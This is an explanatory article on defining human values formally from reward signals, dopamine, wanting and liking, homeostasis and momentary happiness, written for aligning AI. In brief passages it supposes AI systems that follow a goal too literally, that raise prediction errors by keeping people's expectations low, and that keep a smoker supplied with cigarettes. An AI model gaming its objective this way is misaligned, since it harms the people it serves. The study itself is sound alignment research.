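# Formal models of human values based on reward and affect, and their use in specifying aligned AI

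## What a formal model of human values is and why it is wanted

A formal model of human values is a mathematical description of what people care about, exact enough for a computer program to act on. Economists and decision theorists have written such descriptions for more than a century, mostly based on people's choices. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, have proposed starting from reward and affect instead. Reward here means a signal in a brain or a learning program that registers how good or bad the present outcome is and drives learning. Affect is how emotions and moods feel. Psychologists usually describe it by arousal and valence, which is how good or bad something seems on a single scale from negative to positive.

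An AI that is to act on human values needs a definition of them. If its designers don't write one, the quantity they train it to increase will serve as the definition. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, recalls King Midas, who took gold as the measure of wealth and wished that everything he touched would turn into it. He lost his food and his family because his wish left out the other things he valued. A very capable AI would follow the wording of its goal just as literally, so things people value but didn't specify could be lost in the same way.

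One response is value learning, which means building an AI that first finds out what people value and then acts on it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objected that nobody had satisfactorily defined values, not even the advocates of elaborate schemes such as coherent extrapolated volition, which would have an AI work out how people's wishes would develop. Definitions were still often missing ten years later, when Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, although 90% treated them as measurable. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. The sample grew out of four much-cited papers, most of them about training AI systems on human preference ratings, so a high share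 for preferences was to be expected, but this does less to explain the missing definitions. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles and also found the phrase "value alignment" imprecise. They defined it as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that expresses and implements abstract values, which describes the activity without specifying what the values are.

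AI companies describe values in ordinary language. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, "good values" means genuine care combined with practical wisdom, and explicitly not a fixed set of correct values. Readers of such a text must already understand words like "care". A formal model would depend much less on that understanding, and its errors would be easier to find. Worley wants a formal model for this second reason, arguing in *Values, Valence, and Alignment* that errors in a sufficiently precise theory cannot stay hidden.

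### Rankings and utility functions

The standard tool starts from a set of world states, each a complete way the world could be. A person's preferences are a relation on that set. A ≽ B means that the person finds A at least as good as B; if B ≽ A holds as well, the person is indifferent, and if it does not, the person strictly prefers A. Most theories ask for two properties, which the *Preferences* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Completeness requires that for any two states at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. Three kinds of ranking matter here:

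- A partial order is transitive but may leave pairs unranked: someone would rather keep both the pyramids and the giant panda than lose either, and cannot say which loss is worse.
- A weak order ranks every pair and allows ties: tea and coffee are equally good, and both beat water.
- A total order ranks every pair and allows no ties: tea beats coffee, and coffee beats water.

Worley treats the weak order as the standard model of human values because a partial order has too little structure for expected utility theory and a total order has more than the theory requires.

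The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap any stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. Indifference, however, is not always transitive, because perception has limited resolution. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain more sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anybody can tell the first from the last. Inferring values from feelings raises the same problem, because feelings also have limited resolution.

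Completeness is harder to defend. When a person learns more or thinks longer, some gaps in their ranking can close in only one way. Others could close in several ways, and some, perhaps the choice between pyramids and pandas, may never close. An AI with a complete ranking fills all of these gaps, and where the person had no view, whoever built the ranking supplies one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) use this point to criticize preference-based alignment in general. They argue that values may be incommensurable, with no common unit, and that a utility function cannot represent this.

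A utility function u gives each state a number so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. At this stage only the order of the numbers matters. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 1000, 2 and 1. The sizes of the differences become meaningful once the person also ranks gambles. If tea is set at 1 and water at 0, and the person is indifferent between a certain coffee and a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water, then coffee gets 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions, including completeness and transitivity, chooses as if to maximise the expected value of such a function. The function summarises the person's preferences and need not measure pleasure or anything else in the head.

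Some orderly rankings cannot be represented by a utility function. Suppose a person gives honesty absolute priority over comfort, so that comfort only breaks ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, but if honesty and comfort both vary continuously, no assignment of numbers reproduces it. Each degree of honesty would need its own interval of the number line for comfort to vary in, and the line cannot fit that many separate intervals. The economist Gerard Debreu proved this result (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Preferences*). It matters for modeling human values because many people hold some prohibitions this way, as ones that no amount of benefit could outweigh.

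### What a record of choices leaves out

Psychologists have long known that people violate the axioms of utility theory, but Sotala thinks the theory has a much more serious problem, which is that it treats preference as a black box. It models preference as a function that takes in the state of the person and the world and outputs a choice, without describing what happens in between. Economists like this approach because it lets them predict behaviour without knowing anyone's reasons. Sotala argues that it fails as a definition of human values in four ways.

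Inferring values from choices is difficult when a person has conflicting desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In a self-control test called "Less Is More", children know that they will receive the treats on the tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds still tend to point at the tray with five treats, so they receive only two. A model built from their choices would represent them as preferring fewer treats.

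A list of choices also leaves out experience. Wanting a thing and liking it rest on distinct processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without the other. Sotala's intuition is that what people both want and like should count for more than what they merely want, but choices alone do not show whether people like what they choose.

His third complaint is that the black box contains no account of how values change, so nobody can use it to predict how they might develop.

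The last complaint concerns new situations, and he borrows a case from legal history to illustrate it. American law used to hold that a landowner owned everything above the land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". After the aeroplane arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, because otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose the operator to countless trespass suits. The change probably seemed acceptable because landowners lost almost nothing and it made air travel possible. To reach that judgment, one has to know why people wanted to own the air above their fields, and a bare preference for unlimited ownership does not include that reason.

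Defenders of utility functions can rightly reply that a large enough ranking of world states could cover the addict's regret, the difference between wanting and liking, and every change of taste, because world states can include a person's states of mind, their history and the date. Worley makes a similar move, borrowed from the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, and treats each world state as dependent on the events that led to it. But nobody has such a ranking. An AI would have only a finite record of choices, all made before the next invention like the aeroplane, and countless utility functions fit that record but differ on what comes after. To choose among them, the AI needs to know something about how the preferences arose, which a theory of learning might help explain.

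### Reward and value in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program finds out by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible over time. At each step the program is in some state s, acts, receives a reward r (a single number) and arrives in a new state s′. Its value function V(s) is the total reward it can expect from s onwards, given its way of acting, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: a reward one step later counts γ times as much, two steps later γ² times. The program learns V from its own surprises. After each step it computes the reward prediction error

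δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

the reward it received, plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. It then moves V(s) some fraction of the way in the direction of the error.

A simple example has three states: at home, at a bakery counter, and at a table with fresh bread, where the episode ends. The walk from home to the counter is wet and brings a reward of −1. The step from the counter to the table brings +10. The discount factor γ is 0.9, every value starts at 0, and each correction is half of the error.

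| Trip | δ on the walk | V(home) afterwards | δ at the counter | V(counter) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 3.63 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| after many | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

On the first trip, the learner discovers only that the walk is unpleasant. On the second, the counter's value already reflects the bread, so the walk produces a positive error even though it is as wet as before. Eventually V(counter) is 10 and V(home) is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the errors are zero because the learner now expects the bread. If the bakery runs out one morning, the reward is 0 and the error is −10.

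Reward and value differ at every step of this example. The walk has a negative reward but leads to a state of high value. The table, where the reward arrives, has a value of 0 because nothing more will follow. Values also depend on factors other than the reward, such as the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.1, the value of setting out falls to −1 + 0.1 × 10 = 0, and a slightly less patient learner would do better to stay in bed. Anyone modeling human values in these terms therefore has to decide whether a person's impatience is part of their values or a flaw in how they pursue them.

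A formal model also has to settle whether to identify human values with the reward function or the value function, and the shared word "value" is not a reason to choose the latter. An earlier proposal by Eren Sezener, as Sotala describes it, equates a person's values with their reward function, while Sotala looks to mental representations of the value function. On Sezener's view, the person in the example cares about bread, but on Sotala's they may also come to care about the bakery.

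### From measurable signals to values

The proposal is to derive human values from signals like these, which occur in brains and which researchers could in principle measure. Worley prefers to start from valence rather than behaviour because valence is "in theory observable", goes together with values, and leaves the hard questions to neuroscience rather than philosophy. Until the early twentieth century, economists largely held a similar view. They agreed that people choose in pursuit of pleasure, and they derived preference from it. Vilfredo Pareto then argued that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings, because nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. Returning to the earlier approach assumes that such measurement is possible after all.

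Results so far are modest. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that several research groups have extracted reward and error signals from recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) and used them to guide robots that learn by reinforcement. Comparable work on higher-level valuation appears limited. The paper suggests that brain signals could one day show the processes behind people's values, including unintentional ones, whereas preference ratings show only the result. Detecting a brain's reaction to a robot's mistake is still far from detecting a person's view of land ownership.

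Heylighen regards a complete utility function as impossible. Even a simple purchase involves an unlimited number of criteria, and nobody can say whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or one and a half times. Most of the criteria are implicit, so people cannot report them. And because the variables interact, no physical computer could evaluate all their combinations. That people cannot list or weigh their own criteria is, if anything, a reason to measure signals instead of asking. The limit on computation is a more difficult objection. A formula from signals to values might define a ranking without listing every case, just as the rules of chess determine which positions are won though nobody could write them all down. But Worley grants that no finite agent could compute a complete order of world states. An AI would therefore act on an approximation, and the formula's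 usefulness would depend on how good an approximation it allows.

Even good measurements would not settle how the signals relate to values. Writers easily confuse three claims about this relation. The causal claim is that such signals gave people their values. The evidential claim is that the signals indicate, more or less reliably, what a person values. The constitutive claim is that values consist in the signals, or in something the brain computes from them.

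The pleasure a mother took in her son when he was a baby may have helped cause her concern for him, and the dread she feels when he is late home is evidence of that concern. Suppose a sedative removes the dread. If such feelings are only causes or signs of her concern, she may still care as much as ever, and an observer has lost one sign of it. If her concern consists in such feelings, the sedative has removed part of it. An AI that accepted this constitutive claim could count the sedative as changing what she values, while one that accepted only the evidential claim would have to treat it as interfering with a measurement of her values.

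None of the claims follows from another. Heylighen gives a causal account, tracing human values to evolved mechanisms that steer organisms towards survival, but denies that anyone could write the values down as a function. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, whom Worley discusses, holds that valence represents goodness and badness, much as sight can represent a number of dots without counting them. This is close to the evidential claim, and such a representation can be mistaken. Carruthers argues against a "hedonic" account on which valence is value. Worley rejects both positions and makes a constitutive claim, that the brain constructs values out of valence signals, but admits to having only a sketch of an argument for it. Support for the causal claim is the easiest to find in neuroscience, but it does little to support the constitutive claim. A specification in which an AI aims at a function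 of the signals themselves needs the constitutive claim or something very near it.

To get from signals to a goal that an AI could act on, a model has to supply:

1. a choice of signals, with a way to tell the pull towards a thing from the pleasure taken in it;
2. an account of learning, by which passing signals leave lasting values behind, as the bread did for the bakery;
3. a rule of combination that turns many signals into one ranking, or an argument that no single ranking is needed;
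4. a method of inference, since the AI will see only part of anyone's behaviour and less of their brain;
5. a way to resolve conflicts, within one person and between people;
6. conditions of use, because an AI that acts on the model can change the people it describes and the signals it relies on.

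## The signals: reward, wanting, liking and valence in the brain

Anyone building a formal model of values from the brain has to specify which signals it uses. Neuroscientists have studied the firing of dopamine neurons, the desire for a reward, the pleasure it gives, the relief of a bodily need, and people's own ratings of their happiness. These usually go together in daily life. A thirsty person, for example, wants water, enjoys it and feels better afterwards. But experiments can separate these signals, and models of values based on different ones then rank outcomes differently.

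### Dopamine and prediction errors

Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons in the midbrain carry the reward prediction error δ. In monkeys, these neurons fired in a burst when fruit juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal preceded the juice, the signal triggered the burst instead of the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. The errors in the bakery example follow the same pattern.

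Even if this account is right, prediction errors are a poor measure of what people value. After many trips, the bread is as good as ever but no longer produces an error. If we identified values with prediction errors, we would conclude that people do not value the things they can rely on, and an AI that tried to maximise the errors could increase them by keeping people's expectations low. The errors are more useful as evidence about reward, because someone who knew δ, γ and V could work out r.

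Researchers also dispute dopamine's role in reward. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the literature and tested how animals respond to rewards after losing most of their dopamine. They concluded that dopamine makes rewards, and the cues that predict them, attractive, a property they call incentive salience, or "wanting". In their view, dopamine systems produce neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning that follows it.

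### Wanting and liking

Wanting, in this technical sense, draws an animal's attention to a thing and moves the animal to approach it, and it can operate without a conscious desire. Liking is the pleasure of getting the thing. Researchers infer it in rats from facial reactions, such as licking the lips at a sweet taste and gaping at a bitter one. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) attributes wanting to large and robust brain systems that include dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile systems that do not need dopamine.

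*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment designed to separate prediction, wanting and liking in time. Rats learned that a first cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar. The first cue provides most of the information that sugar is coming, so prediction error should be largest there. The second comes right before the sugar, and the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish far more often during it, which suggests that wanting peaked then. Liking should peak at the sugar itself. Some of the rats then received repeated large doses of amphetamine, which make dopamine systems lastingly more excitable. A month later, the experimenters recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region through which the brain's reward circuits send much of their output. The earlier doses and a fresh dose each strengthened the response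 to the second cue in particular, and the two effects added up.

On this evidence, a drug can increase the pull of a reward without making the reward more pleasant or more expected. This inference assumes that each process peaks at its own moment, which fits the nose-poke data but could not be established from the recordings alone. The finding helps explain why some addicts crave a drug they no longer enjoy or expect to enjoy. Zhang and colleagues call such cravings irrational because the urge to take the drug exceeds the addict's prediction of how good it will be. A model that inferred the addict's values from wanting alone would rank the drug near the top.

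### A cue that turns attractive overnight

Wanting can also change independently of learning. Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food, and they dislike very salty water. Experimenters can use drugs to make the rats sodium-deficient overnight, a bodily state they have never experienced.

Amy Tindell and others in the same laboratory published one such experiment in 2009, which Zhang and colleagues report in detail. Rats in their normal state learned that one tone preceded a squirt into the mouth of a solution three times as salty as seawater, a second preceded sugar solution, and a third preceded nothing. Neurons in the ventral pallidum fired strongly only at the sugar tone. The experimenters then depleted the rats of sodium and played the tones without the solutions, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good. The neurons immediately fired at least as much at the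 salt tone as at the sugar tone. Their responses to the other two tones did not change.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found the same reversal in behaviour. A metal lever slid briefly into view before rats received a dose of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats came to find the lever repulsive. When they first encountered the lever again while depleted of sodium, they jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had only ever found such salty water disgusting.

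A value function like the one in the bakery example cannot produce this result. After training, V(tone) is negative, and it changes only after a new prediction error, which requires tasting the salt again. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a factor κ, which represents the animal's current bodily state and acts on the learned value when the cue appears. When κ is 1, the value stays the same. In most cases κ multiplies the value, so hunger makes a food cue more attractive and a full stomach makes it less so. Multiplication fails for the salt tone, however. If the tone's learned value is −1.3 and κ is 5, the product is −6.5, which makes the tone more repulsive than before. For such reversals they add the logarithm of κ instead, which gives −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3 and makes the tone mildly attractive. The formula fits the result, but it does not specify how to calculate κ from the amount of sodium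 in the blood, or when to add and when to multiply.

The salt experiments separate the pull of a cue from what the animal has learned about it, but they do not separate wanting from liking, because sodium depletion raises both. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the general effect, called alliesthesia, in which warmth is more pleasant to someone who is cold and even seawater tastes rewarding to an animal short of sodium. The lever experiment is better evidence than the neural recordings that a cue's pull can truly reverse, because the rats went from being repelled by the lever to approaching it. A neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, so the change at the salt tone might represent a step from no pull to a strong pull, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

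These rats may have come to value salt, or they may always have valued whatever kept their bodies in balance. In either case, a model that assigns salt a fixed value cannot describe the same rat correctly on both of two successive days.

### Reward as a return to balance

One way to avoid fixed numbers is to calculate reward from the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived an idea from the 1940s, that animals act to reduce bodily needs, and joined it to reinforcement learning. They describe the body by a list of regulated quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as temperature or blood sugar, each with an ideal level, or set point, h*. The drive D is a measure of how far the body as a whole is from its set points:

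D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. If an outcome changes the body by an amount K, its reward is the drive that it removes:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose a rat's set point for sodium is 10 units and a drink of salt water adds 3 units. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for sodium alone is the square of the distance between the rat's sodium level and its set point.

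| Sodium before the drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (deprived) | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 (slightly short) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 (sated) | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The same drink is a large reward to the deprived rat and a punishment to the sated one. The reward also depends on the rat's other needs. If the deprived rat is also 6 units short of water, and the drink does nothing for its thirst, the reward for the salt falls from 27 to about 14. Keramati and Gutkin's model requires n > m > 1 to produce this effect. The effect matches experiments in which one need weakens the appeal of things that serve another. Hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour.

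A version of the theory can also explain the salt tone. If a rat has learned what follows the tone, not just how bad it was, it can recalculate the reward from its current state. The predicted 3 units of sodium are worth −9 on training day and 27 on test day, even though the rat has not tasted the salt again in between. The theory thus derives the change that κ only describes, provided that the rat estimates how a salty taste will affect its body in a state it has never been in.

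Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) tested the equations on salt appetite in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. They tuned simulated rats to choose between sodium and potassium solutions as real sodium-depleted rats do, then compared the simulated prediction errors with dopamine measurements. Both were large for the first five doses of sodium and smaller for the next five, as the need for sodium declined. The test is fairly lenient because the dopamine measurements came from five rats, and the researchers scaled both series to the same starting height, so only the size of the decline could differ.

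The theory's bolder prediction is that salt should produce a negative error in sated animals. In support, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that the taste of salt pushed the activity of sated rats' dopamine neurons below its normal level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did. Other experiments, which measured dopamine release instead of firing, found no change in sated rats.

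Digestion is slow, so an animal has to use taste and smell to estimate what a food will do for its body. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but showed no interest in one that sent it straight to the stomach, though both routes satisfied their thirst equally well. The reward therefore depended on the estimate, and estimates can be wrong. Saccharin tastes nourishing but isn't, and lithium salt tastes like sodium. In simulations by Duriez and colleagues, rats that drank both salts learned to value their shared taste at about half the worth of real sodium. An AI that read reward from a brain would inherit such mistakes.

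The scheme does not explain why people keep eating rich food when they are full. Keramati and Gutkin therefore add to the reward a term T that does not depend on need. In the example above, a T of 12 would turn the sated rat's −9 into 3, and the rat would drink. With this term, their simulated animals settle above the set point. They connect T with the brain's opioid system, since drugs that block it make tasty food less pleasant to people. T adds liking to an equation that had left it out, but the modeller chooses its value.

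The theory also gives a reason for impatience. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set points, and that the proof fails without discounting. For example, two rats might each be 6 units short of sodium. One goes straight to the set point, for a reward of 36. The other first lets its shortage grow to 12 units, for a reward of −108, and then returns to the set point, for a reward of 144. Without discounting, both total 36, so the dangerous detour carries no penalty. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the detour totals only −108 + 0.9 × 144 = 21.6. Some impatience therefore makes reward-seeking safe for a body. The proof does not establish how much, and it has little bearing on human decisions such as whether to save for a pension.

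Researchers have also used homeostatic rewards to train artificial agents, as in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*.

### One currency or many

People choose between things that have little in common, such as a restaurant meal and a theatre ticket. Many neuroscientists, with Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher prominent among them, have concluded that the brain does this by converting each option into an amount of a single "common currency" and picking the larger amount. Carruthers gives valence the same role, as the one scale on which the brain weighs pains, pleasures and prospects. If that is right, a modeler's task becomes much easier, because an AI would only have to measure amounts that the brain has already put into the same units.

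The evidence comes mostly from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes. Some neurons there respond to how much an animal values an offered drink, regardless of its flavor. Their activity reflects the offer's drawbacks as well as its benefits, falls as the animal becomes sated, and often predicts the animal's choice.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that such findings do not show that neurons encode value in a common currency. Experimenters estimate value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value, including attention and the vigour of a movement. In the study that first reported value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the neurons responded less to an item when it was paired with a better one than when it was paired with a worse one. A value in a common currency should not depend on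 the other option. The neurons may have been adapting a limited range of firing rates to the options on offer, but Hayden and Niv find it simpler to suppose that the neurons encode a comparison. They add that most neurons in the area show no relation to value, and that some fire less for better options.

They propose a stricter test. If there is a currency, amounts of it should add up, so a new combination of two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should produce the same pattern of activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had run this test.

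Animals can also choose well without any such number. Some reinforcement learning programs learn directly which action to take. When four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, such a program may end with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses perfectly, but its strengths don't show that the fourth action was as good as the third, or that the second was better than the first. An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and others, which Hayden and Niv cite, suggests that people sometimes learn this way. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the option that had won less often and the one that had lost less often, they tended to choose the one that had lost less often. It had been the right choice in its own pair, and that seems to be what they had learned. An AI that inferred values from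 this choice would conclude that they preferred occasional losses to occasional gains.

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to, and deny only that it does so routinely. Their argument also covers only wanting, so a single scale of felt pleasantness could exist even if most choices don't use it. But a model in which valence guides decisions requires choices to use such a scale, and the evidence does not establish that they do. If the brain has no common currency, an AI could still combine many separate comparisons into one ranking, but the rule for combining them would come from its designers, so the ranking could not be justified as a measurement.

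Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, offer an alternative with several scales. It addresses what they call the reward paradox: a program playing a video game can tell from the score how well it is doing, but an animal gets no score from its environment. The taste of an apple is only a sensation, and the animal has to work out what it is worth. They suggest that people do this by comparing their current state with a desired state, or set point, on many dimensions at once, and that these set points include learned goals such as financial stability or moral worth. A student who has decided to become a lawyer, for example, takes steps that bring her closer to that goal rather than searching through every possible future for the most rewarding one.

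Their main experimental support is a game in which participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to how many they had of the scarcer animal. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how unbalanced the zoo was, and activity in another tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance, independently of the total number of animals. But the game rewarded balance, so people had good reason to track it even if they ordinarily value everything on a single scale. Juechems and Summerfield caution that both animals were ultimately converted into money. They also accept that people do some things purely for pleasure, such as taking another bite of dessert when full.

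Their equations resemble those of Keramati and Gutkin, with reward as a reduction in distance, and the results depend heavily on how the dimensions combine. Suppose a person is 2 units short of food and 2 units short of company, and can have either 2 units of one or 1 unit of each. Which option is better depends on a parameter k in the distance formula. Taking 2 units of one leaves a distance of 2 whatever the value of k. Taking 1 unit of each leaves a distance of about 1.4 when k = 2, which is better, 2 when k = 1, which is equal, and 4 when k = 0.5, which is worse. Applied to a whole life, the same parameter would determine whether moderate success in everything is better than one great achievement and neglect of the rest.

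The formula also doesn't specify how many degrees of body temperature equal one unit of sodium, and changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit would make every temperature deviation 1.8 times as large. For bodily needs, Keramati and Gutkin propose that the drive corresponds to how improbable a bodily state is for a member of the species, so that rare deviations count for more and evolution has in effect set the relative weights. No comparable evolutionary record exists for moral worth or professional status. An account with many goals therefore still produces a single number, but it leaves open how to weigh the goals that distinguish human values from those of rats.

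### What momentary happiness follows

Instead of recording neurons, researchers can ask people how they feel. Robb Rutledge and colleagues did so in 2014, repeatedly interrupting a gambling game with the question of how happy the player was at that moment. They compared several equations, and the most successful one, as *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* sets it out, was

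Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ,

where each sum runs over all the rounds j up to the present round t. CR is the amount a player received by choosing a certain reward over a gamble. EV is the average return of a gamble the player chose, and RPE is the difference between its outcome and that average. The weights w₁ to w₃ express how strongly each of these affects the player's mood, and w₀ is the player's baseline. The factor γ looks backwards here, and determines how fast past rounds fade from mood.

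Since the outcome of a gamble is EV + RPE, its contribution just after the round can be rewritten as

w₃ × outcome + (w₂ − w₃) × EV.

If w₂ and w₃ were equal, only outcomes would affect happiness. If w₃ is larger, higher expectations reduce happiness for any given outcome. For example, if w₂ is 1 and w₃ is 2, a player who wins £10 on a gamble with an average return of £5 gains 15 points of happiness, while one who wins £10 when the average was £9 gains 11. Rutledge's group found that happiness rose and fell with prediction errors. According to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, activity in the ventral striatum, a main target of dopamine neurons, also predicted happiness ratings, and a drug that raises dopamine levels amplified the effect of the errors.

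The equation describes only a small part of a person's mood. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, a simpler version based only on recent rewards explained on average 26% of the variation in each person's ratings. Its average γ was 0.4, so a win three rounds ago counted about 6% as much as a win just now. Most of what people mean by a happy life would have to be in the baseline w₀, which the equation does not explain.

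Later work also changed the account of which surprises affect happiness. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) used a game in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Players' happiness followed their errors about probability, which helped them learn the game, but not their errors about the amount of reward, which didn't help them learn. Their choices did take the amounts into account. A model fitted to their choices would therefore represent them as caring about larger rewards, while one fitted to the same players' happiness would represent them as caring about finding out how the game worked.

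These signals can rank the same experiences differently, so an AI's behaviour would depend on which one it used to define a person's values. Consider a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes, enjoys a cup of coffee every morning, and receives an unexpected letter from an old friend. Wanting may be strongest for the cigarette, even though she likes it least of the three. Prediction error is largest for the letter and almost zero for the coffee, because she expected the coffee, and her reported happiness would probably follow the same pattern. A measure of bodily need might rank the coffee first if she was thirsty, but it would not count the letter unless it included a set point for friendship. An AI that defined her values by wanting would keep her supplied with cigarettes, while one that used liking would help her quit.

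## How repeated signals turn into lasting values

Any theory that derives values from reward and affect has to explain how bursts of dopamine that last a fraction of a second could produce values that can last for decades, such as honesty or loyalty to a friend. The bakery example contains part of an answer, since repeated trips gave the counter a value even though only the bread was rewarding. But honesty, unlike a place or an object, covers actions that have nothing visible in common, such as owning up to a broken vase, filling in a tax return correctly and telling a friend that her novel is dull.

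### Concepts that carry feeling

Sotala defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards. The person comes to value these concepts, and the situations they cover, for their own sake. The brain stores at least part of this value as affect, so the concept itself feels good or bad, to a degree that depends on the context.

His argument starts from the fact that learners rarely meet exactly the same situation twice. A value function is therefore useful only if the learner treats similar situations alike, and the similarities that matter are those related to reward. Suppose an action in state s₁ brings a reward, and each of the states s₂ to s₅ has an action that leads to s₁. An organism should then form a common concept for s₂ to s₅, and this concept should resemble its concept of s₁ more than its concept of a state many actions away. A child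 who is hugged for admitting to breaking a vase, and later thanked for returning a lost purse, could form a concept of honesty in this way.

Sotala's evidence for such concepts comes from a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, its internal representations of two screens were close together if the screens had similar values, even when they looked different, and further apart if the screens looked alike but differed in value. But DeepMind had trained the program to compute values from these representations, so it had to group them roughly this way. The result shows that reward can shape concepts, but human concepts may have other origins.

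In one study of affect, teenagers' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. In another, American adults' associations with nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, independently of their general worldview. Affect also spreads from a situation to whatever leads to it, as learned value does. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any situation in which a friend might suggest going, and then about whatever leads to those situations.

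This account explains how values spread better than it explains how they last. Suppose the bakery closes for good but the learner keeps walking to the counter. Under the earlier learning rule, V(counter) halves on every visit, from 10 to 5 to 2.5, and is about 0.01 after ten visits. Sotala calls values that fade like this instrumental, and values that survive the loss of the original reward intrinsic. He gives no mechanism by which instrumental values would become intrinsic. Perhaps several sources of reward support the same concept, so that some remain when others stop.

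Sotala lists emotion and culture as further sources of values. According to appraisal theories, emotions result from how a person evaluates a situation. The death of a parent and the loss of a first treasured possession are very different events, but both cause sadness because the person judges that something valuable is gone forever. Emotions therefore sort situations into kinds and reward or punish each kind. In a simulation by Robert Marinier and John Laird, a program with simple emotions learned faster than one that received feedback only on reaching its goal. For culture, Sotala cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's example of temples in Orissa, India, where foreigners may stay near the entrance, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. Children who grow up with such rules may later find abstract ideas of sacredness self-evident.

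### Why evolution might reward play

Evolution selects for fitness, roughly the number of surviving descendants and relatives an organism leaves. No organism can observe its own lifetime fitness, so it needs rewards that it can detect. Satinder Singh and colleagues described the best possible rewards formally in 2009 and 2010, and Sotala builds on their definition. An agent with reward function r lives in an environment drawn at random from some range, and its life produces a history h. A fitness function F gives each history a number. The optimal reward function is

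r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where E is the average over the range of environments. The agent tries to maximise r and never sees F.

The optimal rewards can differ greatly from fitness. In one of Singh's simulations, agents could act during the first half of their lives, but nothing they did could raise their fitness until the second half. The optimal reward function still rewarded them in "childhood" for learning simple behaviours that they would need later. Suppose an agent lives for 100 days, food is available only from day 51 and only inside boxes, and learning to open boxes takes 20 days. An agent that finds only eating rewarding will start to learn on day 51 and eat on 30 days, while one that also enjoys opening boxes will already know how by then and eat on all 50.

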